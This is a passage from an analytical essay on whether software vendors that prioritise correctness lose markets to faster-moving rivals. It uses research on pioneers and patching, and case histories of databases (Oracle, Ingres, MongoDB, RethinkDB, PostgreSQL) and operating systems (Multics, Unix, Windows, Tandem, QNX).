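As mentioned earlier, Golder and Tellis (1993) found in *Pioneer Advantage* that almost half of pioneers fail. They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell a new type of product, and their main figures cover 36 types. By 1990, only 11 percent of the pioneers still led their markets. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent with failures counted as zero, and 19 percent among survivors.

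Golder and Tellis found that the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly, which they called early leaders, did best. Only 8 percent of them had failed, and 53 percent still led their markets. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. In personal computers, for example, a small company called MITS was first in 1975, and IBM entered in 1981.

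These findings offer a careful vendor only limited reassurance. Golder and Tellis chose early leaders that had already succeeded, but included every pioneer they could find, successful or not. A fair comparison would include every firm that entered five years late, and many of those may have sold very little. They also did not control for product quality. They thought early leaders won by committing large resources to the market, which a firm can do with or without careful testing. Most of the products were household goods such as razors and dishwashers, which their makers cannot patch after sale.

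The value of quality may also depend on when a product arrives. In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) studied the American video game industry from 1995 to 2007. Like Tellis and colleagues, they found that both quality and network effects influenced market share, but network effects could outweigh quality once a generation of products reached its growth and maturity phases. If other software markets work like this, being a year late may hurt a vendor more at the start of a new generation than in a settled market. A late vendor might do better to aim its careful product at the next generation.

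### Whether competition speeds up repairs

A few researchers have studied defects directly by measuring how long vendors take to patch security flaws. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors, which can happen when products share code. They found that vendors responded both to direct rivals with the same flaw and to affected firms in other markets.

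*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), a workshop paper from the same project, reports that competition from similar products brought a patch forward by an average of 52 days. The researchers attributed this to customers comparing vendors and penalising the slow ones. The risk that another affected firm would patch first, and so reveal the flaw to attackers, brought a patch forward by about 24 more days. Vendors with larger sales also patched sooner, which fits the earlier point that a patch costs about the same to write however many customers receive it.

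For web browsers, by contrast, Jo (2024) found in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* that vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, though the benefit shrank when one vendor became too dominant. Jo's 2017 working paper, *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, estimated that a browser maker released a patch about five days earlier when it had one fewer competitor.

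Jo's model suggests why. Browsers are free, so in the model vendors attract users only through security. If there are n equal vendors, and a proportion B of all users will never switch, each vendor's best level of security is proportional to

√((1 − B)(n − 1)) / n

With no loyal users, this gives a level of 0.5 for two vendors, 0.4 for five and 0.3 for ten. A vendor with fewer rivals can win a larger share of the users who are willing to move, so it invests more. But a monopolist has no rivals to win users from, so it invests nothing. If half of all users are loyal, every vendor's level falls by about 30 percent.

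Jo's evidence comes mostly from one company, since about three-quarters of the 586 cases in the working paper involved Microsoft's Internet Explorer. It also covers a single market, whereas Arora and colleagues looked at many products. The two sets of results are compatible if vendors patch faster when doing so affects how many customers they gain or lose, since the number of rivals is only a rough guide to the size of that effect.

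Fast patching is also different from having few defects to begin with. A vendor that ships early and repairs quickly would look good in both studies. A direct test would require scoring defects separately from features across many markets and then tracking sales. No study appears to have done this.

One obstacle to answering this question is that raw defect counts are misleading. *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (2020) explains that reports of crashes and bugs increase with the number of users. If a program has a million users and crashes once a year for each user, its maker could receive a million reports. A program that crashes ten times as often but has 10,000 users could produce 100,000. Comparing those totals with sales would wrongly suggest that buyers prefer the buggier program.

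## Did the more careful database vendors lose?

We have no direct test across many markets, so we have to look at individual contests where we know what each vendor gave up. Databases are a good place to start because buyers expect them to keep records intact, and because engineers tell many stories about careful database firms that lost to careless ones.

In the best-known contests, the more careful databases were Ingres against Oracle, RethinkDB against MongoDB, and PostgreSQL against MySQL. Ingres and RethinkDB lost, but care was clearly part of the reason only for RethinkDB. PostgreSQL trailed MySQL for many years and then overtook it.

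### Oracle and Ingres

A relational database keeps data in tables, which people can search with a query language to find, for example, which employees earn more than their managers. IBM researchers developed the idea in the 1970s, but two small Californian companies, Oracle and Ingres, did the most to sell it to minicomputer owners. Oracle delivered its first product to the CIA in 1979. Three Berkeley professors and their business partners founded Ingres in 1980 to sell a database from the university, and had a commercial version ready the next year.

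Oracle's early software often failed. Ken Jacobs, who joined the company in 1981 and later ran customer support on the East Coast, recalled in the Computer History Museum's group interview *RDBMS Workshop* (2007) that it crashed on one of the first queries he typed. When customers called for help, he often began by asking how old their latest backup was, because they could re-enter the newer data more easily than Oracle could repair the damage. In version 3, released in 1983, a command that copied a table's rows back into the same table could also copy the rows it had just added, so nobody could predict how many would result. When a military customer ran into such a fault in an application that mattered to national security, Jacobs told them that the next version fixed it.

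He thought customers tolerated this because they badly wanted to query their own data and mostly used Oracle for departmental jobs that could survive a failure.

Ingres had a better reputation among engineers. Gary Morgenthaler, its chief executive from 1984 to 1988, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Gary Morgenthaler* (2005) that for a time Ingres won almost 80 percent of its direct contests with Oracle. By his figures, Ingres grew in one year from about half of Oracle's size to almost three-quarters, with revenue of $17.6 million against Oracle's $24 million. A year later, Ingres had $27 million and Oracle had $48 million. Ingres took in about $126 million the year it was sold, while Oracle had nearly $700 million in 1989, according to a former manager at the workshop.

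Morgenthaler blamed the turn on IBM. Around 1983, IBM announced DB2, a relational database that would use the query language SQL. Ingres used another language, QUEL. Many specialists thought QUEL was better, and Morgenthaler said that Ted Codd, who invented the relational model, apologised to him personally for SQL's success. But customers wanted to match IBM. Oracle had built its product from IBM's published research on SQL and was already compatible. Ingres tried a layer that translated SQL into QUEL, found that it wasn't good enough, and rewrote the core of its product, which Morgenthaler said delayed it by 12 to 18 months. A former Ingres engineer gave a similar explanation in a comment on *20th Century DBMS success and failure*, a blog post about the industry's history, but remembered the delay as several years. Ingres was late because it had built its product around QUEL, not because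 of extra testing.

Dave Kellogg, who worked at Ingres for seven years and became its director of product marketing, gave other reasons in *Ingres*, a blog post about the company's defeat. Oracle ran on more kinds of computer and behaved the same way on all of them, while Ingres adapted its product to each machine and dropped functions to fit it into a PC's small memory. Oracle could also lock a single row while someone changed it. Ingres locked a whole page of neighbouring rows, so a clerk might have to wait for another clerk who was working on a different record. Oracle's salespeople brought this up almost every time they competed with Ingres for a customer, although Oracle had locked entire tables until 1988.

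Kellogg's list includes one matter of correctness, on which Oracle did better. Suppose a report is adding up a bank's accounts while a clerk moves $100 from one account to another. If the report reads the first account before the transfer and the second one after it, it counts the $100 twice. Oracle avoided this by showing every figure as it stood when the query began. Ingres could avoid it only by making the clerk wait. Customers who didn't want the report to hold up other work had to turn off the protection and risk a wrong total. Kellogg thought customers were right to insist on Oracle's solution. Ingres's engineers considered it somewhat unnecessary and hard to add, and expected the salespeople to make sales despite the problem.

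*20th Century DBMS success and failure* says Oracle and Ingres both did a poor job on quality, though Oracle somehow seemed more mature. The former engineer who commented on the post thought Ingres worked better to the end, except when people read and updated data at the same time. On this evidence, it is hard to say that Ingres put correctness first. Its people seem to have cared most about elegant design and to have sometimes overlooked correctness that customers needed.

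The two firms also approached sales very differently. Oracle aimed to double its revenue every year and paid its staff accordingly. Around 1985 it began a campaign to put Ingres out of business, called "shut off the oxygen". Kellogg recalled that Ingres planned to grow by about 50 percent a year, spent too little on sales and marketing, and gave him about ten bosses in four or five years. In 1988 Ingres's board replaced Morgenthaler with a manager he considered unfit for the job, and the company was soon losing money. Both men had reasons to blame other people's decisions, but their accounts agree that Oracle sold much harder.

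Haste did eventually hurt Oracle's business. It rewrote half of the database for version 6, released in 1988, and the result was unstable for a long time. Customers refused to pay for software they could not use. Jacobs said that these failures, along with overly aggressive counting of sales, contributed to a crisis in 1991 in which Oracle needed outside money to meet its payroll. Ingres could not take advantage because a company called ASK had already bought it. Sybase and Informix gained instead, until Oracle recovered with version 7 in 1992 and began to spend more on quality control.

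IBM may have been the most careful of these vendors. One of its researchers told the workshop that a colleague had thought DB2 could not ship until it had no bugs. DB2 became generally available in 1985, six years after Oracle's first delivery. Jacobs said that this delay helped Oracle win customers with smaller budgets and less critical work. On IBM's own mainframes, however, DB2 destroyed the business of the independent vendors who had arrived long before it. Being late did not stop IBM there, because its customers already depended on its computers and trusted its name.

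### MongoDB and RethinkDB

MongoDB and RethinkDB are easier to compare. Both stored documents, which are records whose fields can differ, and both were free to download. MongoDB appeared in 2009. RethinkDB's founders started their company the same year but didn't release their document database until late 2012. The company closed in 2016.

Much of MongoDB's early reputation for speed came from unacknowledged writes. When a program saves a record, it normally waits for the database to confirm that it has the data. With an unacknowledged write, the program continues without waiting and receives no error if the database rejects the record or crashes before storing it. Until November 2012, MongoDB's standard connection software used unacknowledged writes by default.

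Suppose a program saves 10,000 records one after another. Sending each record takes 0.05 milliseconds, getting a reply takes another 0.5 milliseconds, and putting the record safely on disk takes 5 milliseconds.

| What the program waits for | Time for 10,000 records |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 seconds |
| A reply that the database has received the record | 5.5 seconds |
| A reply that the record is on disk | 55.5 seconds |

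RethinkDB's founder, Akhmechet, complained that people trying the database often wrote quick scripts to time the insertion of ten thousand documents and never read the documents back, so the scripts could not detect lost records. By default, RethinkDB confirmed a write only once it was on disk, so it was bound to look slow in these tests.

If early MongoDB's manual described writes as unacknowledged, the database guaranteed so little that it could lose a write and still count as correct. A developer who compared only speed may not have known that the products had different guarantees.

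Akhmechet wrote that he and his colleagues had optimised for the "wrong metrics of goodness" (correctness, a simple interface and consistency), which he traced to the "worse is better" essay. Software with these qualities took so long to build that the company was three years behind the market. By the time he was confident enough to recommend RethinkDB for serious use, almost everyone was asking how it differed from MongoDB. In mid-2014 he and his colleagues realised that they could not compete directly, so they added a way to send changes to applications as they happened. They were then three years behind Firebase and Meteor, which had specialised in that problem.

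Care caused part of the delay, but the company had also begun with a MySQL component designed for solid-state drives before it switched to the document database. Akhmechet also admitted that the founders had no feel for products or markets. They tried to build a good database in general, while developers wanted a good way to do a particular job, such as storing and analysing logs.

RethinkDB also lacked features that mattered to careful buyers. Until version 2.1 in 2015, if one machine in a group failed, a person had to check that it was down and promote a replacement. In a group of five machines, about a fifth of the data could be unavailable until someone did this. MongoDB had offered automatic replacement since 2010. Other users complained that RethinkDB stored every number in a format that cannot distinguish between some very large whole numbers or represent $0.10 exactly, which is awkward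 for a program that handles money.

Akhmechet also blamed the market. Developers like building tools for one another and often give them away, so prices fall towards zero. Thousands of people used RethinkDB, often at work, but most would not have paid the price of a coffee for a lifetime's use. He estimated that a firm selling to businesses might need a hundred leads to make one sale, and a firm selling developer tools ten times as many. In his rough judgment, the bad market and the wrong priorities each cut the company's value by a factor of 10 to 100.

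But MongoDB was selling in the same market, so low prices help explain why the second-placed firm could not survive, but not why MongoDB was first. The market did not stay poor, either. In early 2017, Akhmechet guessed that MongoDB's revenue was $140 million to $160 million a year. EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026) reports revenue of $781.7 million for the three months to 31 October 2026, up 24 percent on a year earlier, and an operating profit of $34.1 million.

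Revenue from Atlas, MongoDB's hosted database service, grew even faster, by 29 percent. Akhmechet had looked at this kind of business and judged it too small because the firms he knew of had about 30 employees and took in less than $10 million each. MongoDB launched Atlas in 2016. RethinkDB was working on its own cloud service that year but ran out of money before shipping it.

MongoDB also became much more careful over about a decade. In 2011 it began keeping an on-disk journal by default, so the database could recover after a crash. In 2012 it made acknowledged writes the default. At the end of 2014 it bought WiredTiger, a small company whose founders had long experience building storage software, and later made WiredTiger's storage engine the default. In 2018 it added transactions that span several documents, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. Since 2021, a write has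 by default needed confirmation from a majority of the machines that hold copies of the data.

Akhmechet used to resent it when people congratulated MongoDB on an improvement, but he came to consider it an excellent product. MongoDB's history is a counterexample to Lampson's warning that dependability is hard to add later, although adding it took years and MongoDB had the money to buy another firm's work. The later improvements did not help customers whose records had disappeared before 2012.

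Of the three contests, this one comes closest to showing that buyers punished correctness. The two products were similar, developers could try both for free, and RethinkDB's founder thought that putting correctness first had made it late to market and slow in performance tests. But RethinkDB also started late, lacked some features and was poorly sold, so it is impossible to say how much of its defeat came from putting correctness first.

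### A way for buyers to check

If developers chose MongoDB because they could measure its speed but not its safety, public tests of safety might have changed their minds. In 2013 the engineer Kyle Kingsbury began publishing such tests under the name Jepsen. He set up a database on several machines, disrupted the network between them, and checked whether the database still met its stated guarantees.

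Jepsen's *RethinkDB 2.1.5* (2016) describes one of these tests. RethinkDB ran on five machines, each with a copy of the data. For about 500 seconds, a program cut the network in half every ten seconds and then repaired it, while ten clients kept reading and changing small numbers in the database. The test recorded when each request began, when it ended and what answer came back. Another program then searched for an order in which a single copy of the data, handling each request instantly, would have given the same answers. If no such order existed, the database had given at least one wrong answer.

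In one run, a client wrote the number 3 and another client read it, but a third client then read 0, an older value. When a network splits, a machine that has lost contact with most of the others may briefly keep acting as the leader and can accept a change that the rest of the group never receives.

This error appeared with the weakest settings, which RethinkDB did not promise would prevent it. With the strictest settings, under which most machines have to confirm every read and write, the test found no errors. A second test that month, which also added and removed machines while the database was running, found a serious fault that RethinkDB quickly fixed.

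Even RethinkDB, which put correctness first, gave up some of it for faster reads. Its default settings were strict for writes but loose for reads, so a program might see an out-of-date value after a failure. Strict reads took longer because the machine in charge had to contact the others before answering.

RethinkDB paid for this test, just as vendors paid the laboratories that Anderson criticised. But Jepsen publishes its reports and testing code, so rivals and customers can repeat the work. A bigger limitation is that any test covers only some conditions. This one did not include machines losing power, for example. Some vendors therefore also check their designs mathematically, as Amazon has done for its database services.

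Jepsen's report on RethinkDB came out in January 2016, nine months before the company closed, and by then most of its potential customers had already chosen MongoDB. It is also unclear how much buyers care about such reports. In 2020 Kingsbury found that MongoDB's transactions could break their guarantees even at the strictest settings. MongoDB fixed faults he had reported, and its business kept growing. Jepsen's reports may do more to make vendors repair their products than to change which products customers buy.

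### MySQL and PostgreSQL

A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as one. To move $100 between two accounts, a program has to subtract it from one and add it to the other. If the machine fails between the two steps, the money disappears. A database that supports transactions will either finish both steps or undo the first. It also keeps other programs from reading the balances between the two steps.

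MySQL, first released in 1995, did not support transactions in its early years, so programmers had to guard against half-finished changes themselves. It also did not enforce links between tables, so a shop's database could contain an order from a customer who did not exist. If a program supplied an impossible date or a name too long for its field, MySQL often stored a different value instead of rejecting the input. In return, it was simple and fast for the many websites that mostly read data.

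PostgreSQL grew out of a project that Michael Stonebraker, one of the founders of Ingres, began at Berkeley in 1986. Its developers put more emphasis on transactions and rejecting bad data. Early versions were slower for simple jobs and harder to set up. PostgreSQL had no native Windows version until 2005, and until 2010 users needed separate software to keep a live copy of a database on another machine.

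At first, most developers preferred MySQL, and in 2008 Sun Microsystems paid $1 billion for the company behind it. MySQL's ease of use remained an advantage long afterwards. *Postgres is hot, but developers haven't lost their love for MySQL*, an article reposted on the Nasni Consultants website, quoted a developer around 2020 who said that for an ordinary web application, MySQL was better to use in the first five minutes. His reason, given before the contest was over, concerned neither correctness nor running speed.

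PostgreSQL later overtook MySQL. EnterpriseDB's *PostgreSQL's incredible trip to the top with developers* (2025) traces the change through annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. EnterpriseDB sells PostgreSQL services, so it has a commercial interest in this account, but the figures are public. In 2017 PostgreSQL was in fourth place, almost 30 percentage points behind MySQL. In 2020, 36.1 percent of the developers surveyed used PostgreSQL and 55.6 percent used MySQL. DevClass (2023) reported that PostgreSQL had moved ahead, with 45.55 percent against MySQL's 41.09 percent. By 2025 PostgreSQL had reached 55.6 percent and led MySQL by more than 15 points.

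Users also seem happier with PostgreSQL. In 2025, 65.5 percent of its users wanted to keep using it, compared with 45.7 percent of MongoDB's and 43.2 percent of MySQL's, according to Stack Overflow (2025).

Surveys like these do not measure how much work each database does. As DevClass pointed out, MySQL or its close relative MariaDB runs most sites built with the publishing program WordPress, and those sites' owners are unlikely to answer a survey for programmers. Datadog's *State of Postgres* (2026) uses data from the software that Datadog monitors for its customers. It counted an organisation as a PostgreSQL user if any of its applications connected to a PostgreSQL database in production. The share of organisations using PostgreSQL rose from 54 percent in July 2024 to 60 percent in May 2026, ahead of every other database of its kind. The sample includes only firms that pay for monitoring,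 and a firm with one small PostgreSQL database counts the same as a firm with a thousand, so the figure measures how widely these firms have adopted PostgreSQL but is weak evidence of how heavily they use it.

The dates do not fit well with the idea that buyers eventually recognised the more correct product. MySQL offered transactions from 2001 through an add-on called InnoDB, and made InnoDB the default in 2010. PostgreSQL did not take the lead among surveyed developers until 2023, more than a decade after MySQL had fixed its worst omission.

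Other things had changed by then. Oracle had acquired MySQL when it bought Sun in 2010, and some developers did not trust Oracle to maintain a free rival to its own database. Cloud companies had made PostgreSQL much easier to set up. Datadog also points to PostgreSQL's extensions, which add functions such as searching maps or storing data for AI applications, and to AI coding assistants, which overwhelmingly choose PostgreSQL for new projects. PostgreSQL's careful design may have helped with some of this, since an orderly system is easier to extend, but nobody has measured how much.

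PostgreSQL shows that a careful product can stay behind for many years and still win. In the personal-computer markets that Tellis and colleagues studied, better products took the lead after about two years on average. A company that had to wait as long as PostgreSQL would probably have run out of money first.

PostgreSQL could wait because no single company had to pay for it. The university and its research funders supported the early work, and since 1996 volunteers and employees of many companies have developed it. Some of those companies sell support for PostgreSQL, and others just use it. When one stops contributing, the rest can continue. The project has no sales target and no investors who expect their money back within ten years. Because it gives its software away, it loses no sales income by waiting, though it can still lose users and volunteers to a faster rival.

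Companies that tried to sell the same technology did not have this patience. Stonebraker and Morgenthaler helped found Illustra in the 1990s to sell a commercial version of the Berkeley database. Informix bought Illustra, and IBM later bought Informix's database business. The free version outlived Illustra and became far more popular than the commercial one.

Open code does not guarantee success, however. When RethinkDB closed, a foundation bought the rights to its code and volunteers maintained it, but the project has remained small. PostgreSQL, by contrast, already had many users and several companies that depended on it when MySQL was at its strongest.

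Even when a careful database project eventually wins the market, the people who worked on it during the delay may not profit. In 2025 the data company Databricks agreed to pay about $1 billion for Neon, a firm founded four years earlier to run PostgreSQL for customers. Neon's engineers had built a new way to store the data, but most of the database they were selling was the work of people who had been improving it since the 1980s and 1990s.

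### SQLite and FoundationDB

SQLite is another careful database that spread without a large company behind it. Richard Hipp released it in 2000 as a small piece of code that programmers put inside their own applications, so it needs no separate database server. It is now in every iPhone and Android phone. Its developers have written hundreds of lines of test code for each line of the database, and their tests exercise every branch in the program. Much of this testing came after SQLite had begun to spread on phones, so, like MongoDB, it became more careful after its early success.

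SQLite leaves out many features. For example, it lets only one program at a time write to a database. This limit makes it unsuitable for a busy bank but fine for storing the messages on one person's phone, and it gives the developers less to test. They give the code away and earn money from support contracts, fees from companies that depend on it, and sales of specialised tests. With only a few people to pay, they have never needed the revenue that RethinkDB's investors hoped for. In the 2023 survey that DevClass reported, 30.9 percent of developers used SQLite.

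FoundationDB was a company with investors, like RethinkDB, and it went even further to find faults before release. Its engineers built a simulator that ran a whole group of database machines inside one program, with simulated network failures, disk errors and power cuts. Because the simulator controlled every event, engineers could replay a failure exactly until they found its cause. The company began in 2009 and released its first full version in 2013, four years after MongoDB did.

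Apple bought FoundationDB in March 2015. It did not disclose the price, so we cannot tell how well the investors did, but it later used the database for important parts of iCloud. That looks more like a reward for good engineering than a rescue. The purchase was bad for other customers, because the software was withdrawn from public download. Until Apple released the code in 2018, developers who wanted to start using one of the most thoroughly tested databases in the world could not get it. Buyers who worry about losing access in this way have a good reason to prefer a larger vendor, even if its product is less reliable.

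## Did careful operating systems lose to faster-moving ones?

Buyers who replace an operating system usually have to replace the programs written for it too, so a careful latecomer should have a harder time in this market than in databases. Multics, one of the most secure systems of its day, ended up with far fewer users than Unix. But Tandem and QNX sustained businesses selling careful operating systems, and Microsoft kept its lead after stopping work on Windows for ten weeks to improve its security.

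### Multics and Unix

MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began Multics in the mid-1960s as a "computer utility", a large machine that many customers would share. Some might be rivals, so the system had to protect them from one another. Multics fell far behind schedule, and Bell Labs left in April 1969. Two Bell Labs programmers, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, started Unix that year. Honeywell took over General Electric's computer business and sold Multics from 1973.

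Ritchie wrote in *On the Security of UNIX* (1977) that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". Any user could fill the disk, so a few lines of code that kept creating directories would stop the machine for everyone. Ritchie added that such trouble was rare at Bell Labs, where nobody was malicious and the machines had room to spare. *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by the Multics developer Van Vleck, says that Multics limited what each user could consume.

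Multics also had better defences against a common error called a buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 20-character name and someone sends it 200 characters. In C, the language of Unix, the program may copy all 200 and overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which can let an attacker take control. Karger and Schell explain in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Multics programmers used PL/I, a language that required them to state a maximum length, and the compiled program cut off anything longer. The hardware also prevented data from being run as a program.

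Multics and Unix also treated errors differently. A Harvard course page quotes Van Vleck telling Ritchie that half the code he wrote for Multics was for recovering from errors. Ritchie replied that Unix left all that out, and that when something went wrong, the machine crashed and someone shouted down the hall for a reboot.

Multics was still vulnerable to a determined attacker. Karger and Schell broke into it for the US Air Force in the early 1970s and planted a back door, which Honeywell unknowingly shipped to the Pentagon.

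*Multics 84 Sites* (2025) lists every place that ran Multics between 1967 and 2000, including the Pentagon, Ford and about 30 French institutions. *History and Timeline*, from the organisation that owns the Unix trademark, reports 10 Unix installations in 1972, 100,000 in 1984 and 1.2 million in 1989. Some Multics sites were very large, and General Motors alone had 14,000 users, but Unix was still much more widely used.

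Honeywell was selling Multics two years before Unix became widely available outside Bell Labs, so Unix did not win by reaching buyers first. Earl Boebert, who had worked on Multics, suggested in a 2004 talk that Multics failed because of an American taste for "crap in a hurry". Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, disagreed and blamed economics. By 1973, he argued, Multics was an excellent answer to the problems of 1964, but customers were moving to small machines that a single department could own.

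Cole, an early Unix user, recalls in the memoir *Unix* that a computer just big enough to run Unix cost $50,000 to $150,000 in 1977. Large systems started at about $500,000 and often cost millions. Many university departments could therefore afford a Unix machine but not a mainframe.

Thompson and Ritchie rewrote Unix in C in 1973, which made it possible to move it to other makers' computers. Multics depended on special hardware that divided memory into separately protected pieces and ranked programs by how much access they were allowed. As other computer makers abandoned these features, Multics could not run on the cheaper machines customers were moving to. Its designers' concern for security was partly responsible, because the hardware was there for protection. But Shapiro points out that later systems achieved similar security on ordinary processors, so a careful system did not have to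 be tied to one manufacturer.

Licensing helped Unix too. AT&T, Bell Labs' parent company, had settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to stay out of the computer business and license its inventions to anyone who asked. Universities got Unix with its full source code for a $150 copying charge. AT&T offered no support, so users helped one another. Students who had learned Unix later asked for it at work. Multics also came with its source code, as its developers Van Vleck, Gintell and colleagues note in a list correcting myths about the system. But few people had a Honeywell mainframe to run it on.

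Van Vleck and colleagues say Multics won many competitive trials, including ones for the US Geological Survey, Bell Canada and several universities. They are not neutral, but if they are right, buyers who could afford a mainframe often preferred the more careful system. Honeywell and its affiliates earned several hundred million dollars from Multics. They also sold other operating systems that competed with it for money, and cancelled its development in the mid-1980s, when no senior executive would defend it. Some customers kept using it for more than a decade because they couldn't find a substitute. The last site, at Canada's defence department, closed in 2000.

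So Multics is weak evidence that buyers punish correctness. Like the rivals that Bourbaki described, it was already too expensive for most people who chose Unix. The strongest argument against its design is that it made the system depend on expensive hardware.

### Windows before and after the 2002 memo

Microsoft is a closer comparison because in the 1990s it sold both a careful and a less careful system under the name Windows. The older line ran on top of DOS, and a faulty program could overwrite the system's memory and crash the whole computer. Windows NT, released in 1993 after almost five years of work, kept programs' memory separate.

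Most consumers bought Windows 95 instead of Windows NT, the more correct product. Windows 95 could run in 4 megabytes of memory, while NT needed at least 12. At about $30 a megabyte, the extra memory cost roughly $240. Many games and accessories also did not work with NT, partly because it protected the system by stopping programs from controlling the hardware directly.

Memory became cheap, Microsoft improved NT's compatibility, and in October 2001 it released Windows XP, a consumer system based on NT. From then on, people who bought an ordinary PC got the sturdier system by default.

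Windows XP was still far from secure. According to *Programming Windows*, the journalist Paul Thurrott's history of Windows, XP's good start ended less than two months after release, when researchers reported a flaw that let attackers take over a machine remotely. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all employees a memo on "trustworthy computing", telling them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The Register, which published the memo, suspected it was a public relations exercise.

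Microsoft then stopped the development work of 8,500 Windows engineers. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) described a one-month halt, but Gates said it lasted ten weeks in *Gates Memo*, an email he sent to customers a year later. The engineers took security training, reviewed existing code and practised thinking like attackers. This last exercise uncovered half of the bugs they found. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, reported that the company had spent more than $100 million in six months, mostly because of the halt. Gates put the cost of improving Windows security throughout 2002 at more than $200 million.

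The main product to ship late was the server edition of Windows. *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server* (Galli, 2002) reported in March that Microsoft had moved the release to the second half of the year, citing its security work as one reason. The product went on sale in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003. Microsoft said it had been willing to delay the release for the sake of quality.

But a ten-week halt cannot by itself explain a delay of nearly ten months. The product was already late, since Microsoft had planned to release it with XP, as Directions on Microsoft noted that October. Fixing the problems the review found may have caused some of the remaining delay.

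The review seems to have helped. Microsoft's security staff later counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in the period after its release, and 62 for its predecessor over a similar period. But the review did little for the hundreds of millions of PCs already in use. After two worms spread through Microsoft software in 2003, the company assigned some of its Windows engineers to a large security update for XP. One Microsoft manager says in *Programming Windows* that the company had first planned a different update. The security update came out in August 2004 and contributed to the delay of Windows Vista, which reached consumers more than five years after XP.

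Microsoft's market share hardly fell. Windows stayed on more than nine in ten PCs throughout these years, and in 2005 customers spent more on Windows servers than on Unix servers for the first time, according to the research firm IDC. These figures don't show that customers valued the extra security, because a company with hundreds of Windows programs would have found it very hard to switch.

Microsoft could also easily afford the work. It took in $28.4 billion in the year to June 2002, so $200 million was less than three days' sales. A start-up with 18 months of cash would spend an eighth of it during a ten-week halt. NT was possible partly because sales of DOS and the older Windows paid for its long development.

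Microsoft's dominant position gave it the means to be careful but little reason to be. It had led the PC market for more than a decade before Gates wrote his memo. Some much smaller companies were careful from the start because they found customers who would pay for it.

### Tandem's paired processes

James Treybig founded Tandem in 1974 to sell computers to businesses that lost a lot of money whenever a machine stopped. Its NonStop system had at least two processors, each with its own memory, and two paths to every disk. Each important program ran as a pair of processes, one doing the work and the other waiting on a different processor.

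Suppose a customer asks a cash machine for $100. The working process first sends its partner a message describing the request, including a serial number. It then changes the balance and replies to the cash machine. Every processor also sends the others a message once a second to show that it is running. If one stops sending these messages, the others treat it as failed and the partner takes over. The partner can finish the withdrawal from the last message it received, and the serial number keeps it from deducting the $100 twice.

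This makes a long stoppage from hardware failure very unlikely. If a processor fails once a year and takes four hours to repair, a business with one processor loses four hours a year. With two, it stops only if the second fails during those four hours. If the failures are independent, that happens about

2 × 4 / 8,760 = 0.0009

times a year, or once in 1,100 years.

Real systems did much worse, because other things failed besides processors. Jim Gray, a Tandem engineer, studied reports from more than 2,000 systems in 1985 and found an average of 7.8 years between failures. He thought the true figure was about half that, since customers did not report every failure. Hardware caused only 18 percent of the reported failures, while mistakes in running and maintaining the machines caused 42 percent.

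The pairs also turned out to protect against many software faults. Gray looked at 132 faults in one program and found that the partner failed in the same way only once. Most of the faults depended on unusual timing, so they disappeared when the partner tried again under slightly different conditions.

All this required extra hardware and slowed the system, since the processes had to keep exchanging messages. A bank that loses $50,000 an hour when its cash machines stop would save $200,000 a year by avoiding four hours of downtime. An office that loses $500 an hour would save only $2,000, and should buy something cheaper. Tandem's customers were mainly banks, stock exchanges and telephone companies. A salesman could also show buyers what they were paying for by pulling a processor board out of a running machine, a more convincing demonstration than most security products allow.

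Tandem depended less than Microsoft on having thousands of outside programs, because banks wrote much of their own software and a few specialist firms supplied the rest. Tandem's annual sales reached about $2 billion in the early 1990s, but it lost $518 million in 1993. By then ordinary computers had become more reliable, and groups of Unix machines offered a cheaper way to survive failures. For many customers, Tandem's remaining advantage in reliability no longer justified its price.

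Tandem's customers paid for correctness for more than twenty years before the company lost its independence in 1997. Compaq bought it for about $3 billion, too high a price for a mere rescue. Tandem's NonStop system then passed to Hewlett-Packard and later to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which still sells it, now on standard Intel processors.

### Why QNX succeeded in cars and failed in phones

QNX is a small operating system that two former University of Waterloo students began selling in the early 1980s. In most systems, the code that controls a disk or a network connection runs inside the kernel, the part with full control of the machine, so one mistake in that code can crash everything. QNX keeps the kernel very small and runs such code as separate programs. If one crashes, the system can restart it while the rest keeps working. The parts have to communicate by sending messages, which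 takes extra time.

Careful operating systems appeal to makers of medical devices, factory equipment and above all cars, because recalls make it expensive to ship early and fix later. Carmakers also choose the operating system and arrange for the software that runs on it, and few drivers know or care which one they have.

BlackBerry, which bought QNX in 2010, said that more than 275 million vehicles used it by early 2026. QNX's revenue was $236 million in the year to February 2025, more than two-fifths of BlackBerry's sales. QNX is a good business, but its revenue is small for software used in so many vehicles.

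QNX has also won a customer from a less dependable rival. Ford's touchscreen system, built on Microsoft software, drew years of complaints about crashes and slow responses, and in 2014 Ford announced a replacement built on QNX. Journalists reported that QNX was also cheaper and more flexible. Ford's own programs may have caused some of the problems too, so we cannot attribute the switch to reliability alone.

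BlackBerry also used QNX in phones. It released the QNX-based BlackBerry 10 in January 2013, after several delays and more than five years after the first iPhone. BlackBerry 10 had about 70,000 applications at launch, while Apple's and Google's phones each had about ten times as many. Instagram never made a version for it. Because BlackBerry 10 came late, the network effect favored its rivals. Within eight months BlackBerry had written off more than $900 million, mostly for phones it could not sell.

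QNX's kernel was much the same in phones and cars, so its design is unlikely to explain the difference in outcome. Phone buyers wanted applications from thousands of other firms, and a crash only annoyed them for a minute. Cars needed far fewer outside applications, and faults were expensive for carmakers. QNX's advantage in cars may be shrinking now that many carmakers use Google's Android for the central screen, where drivers expect familiar applications. But QNX remains common in instruments and driver assistance.

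### OpenBSD and the program that spread without it

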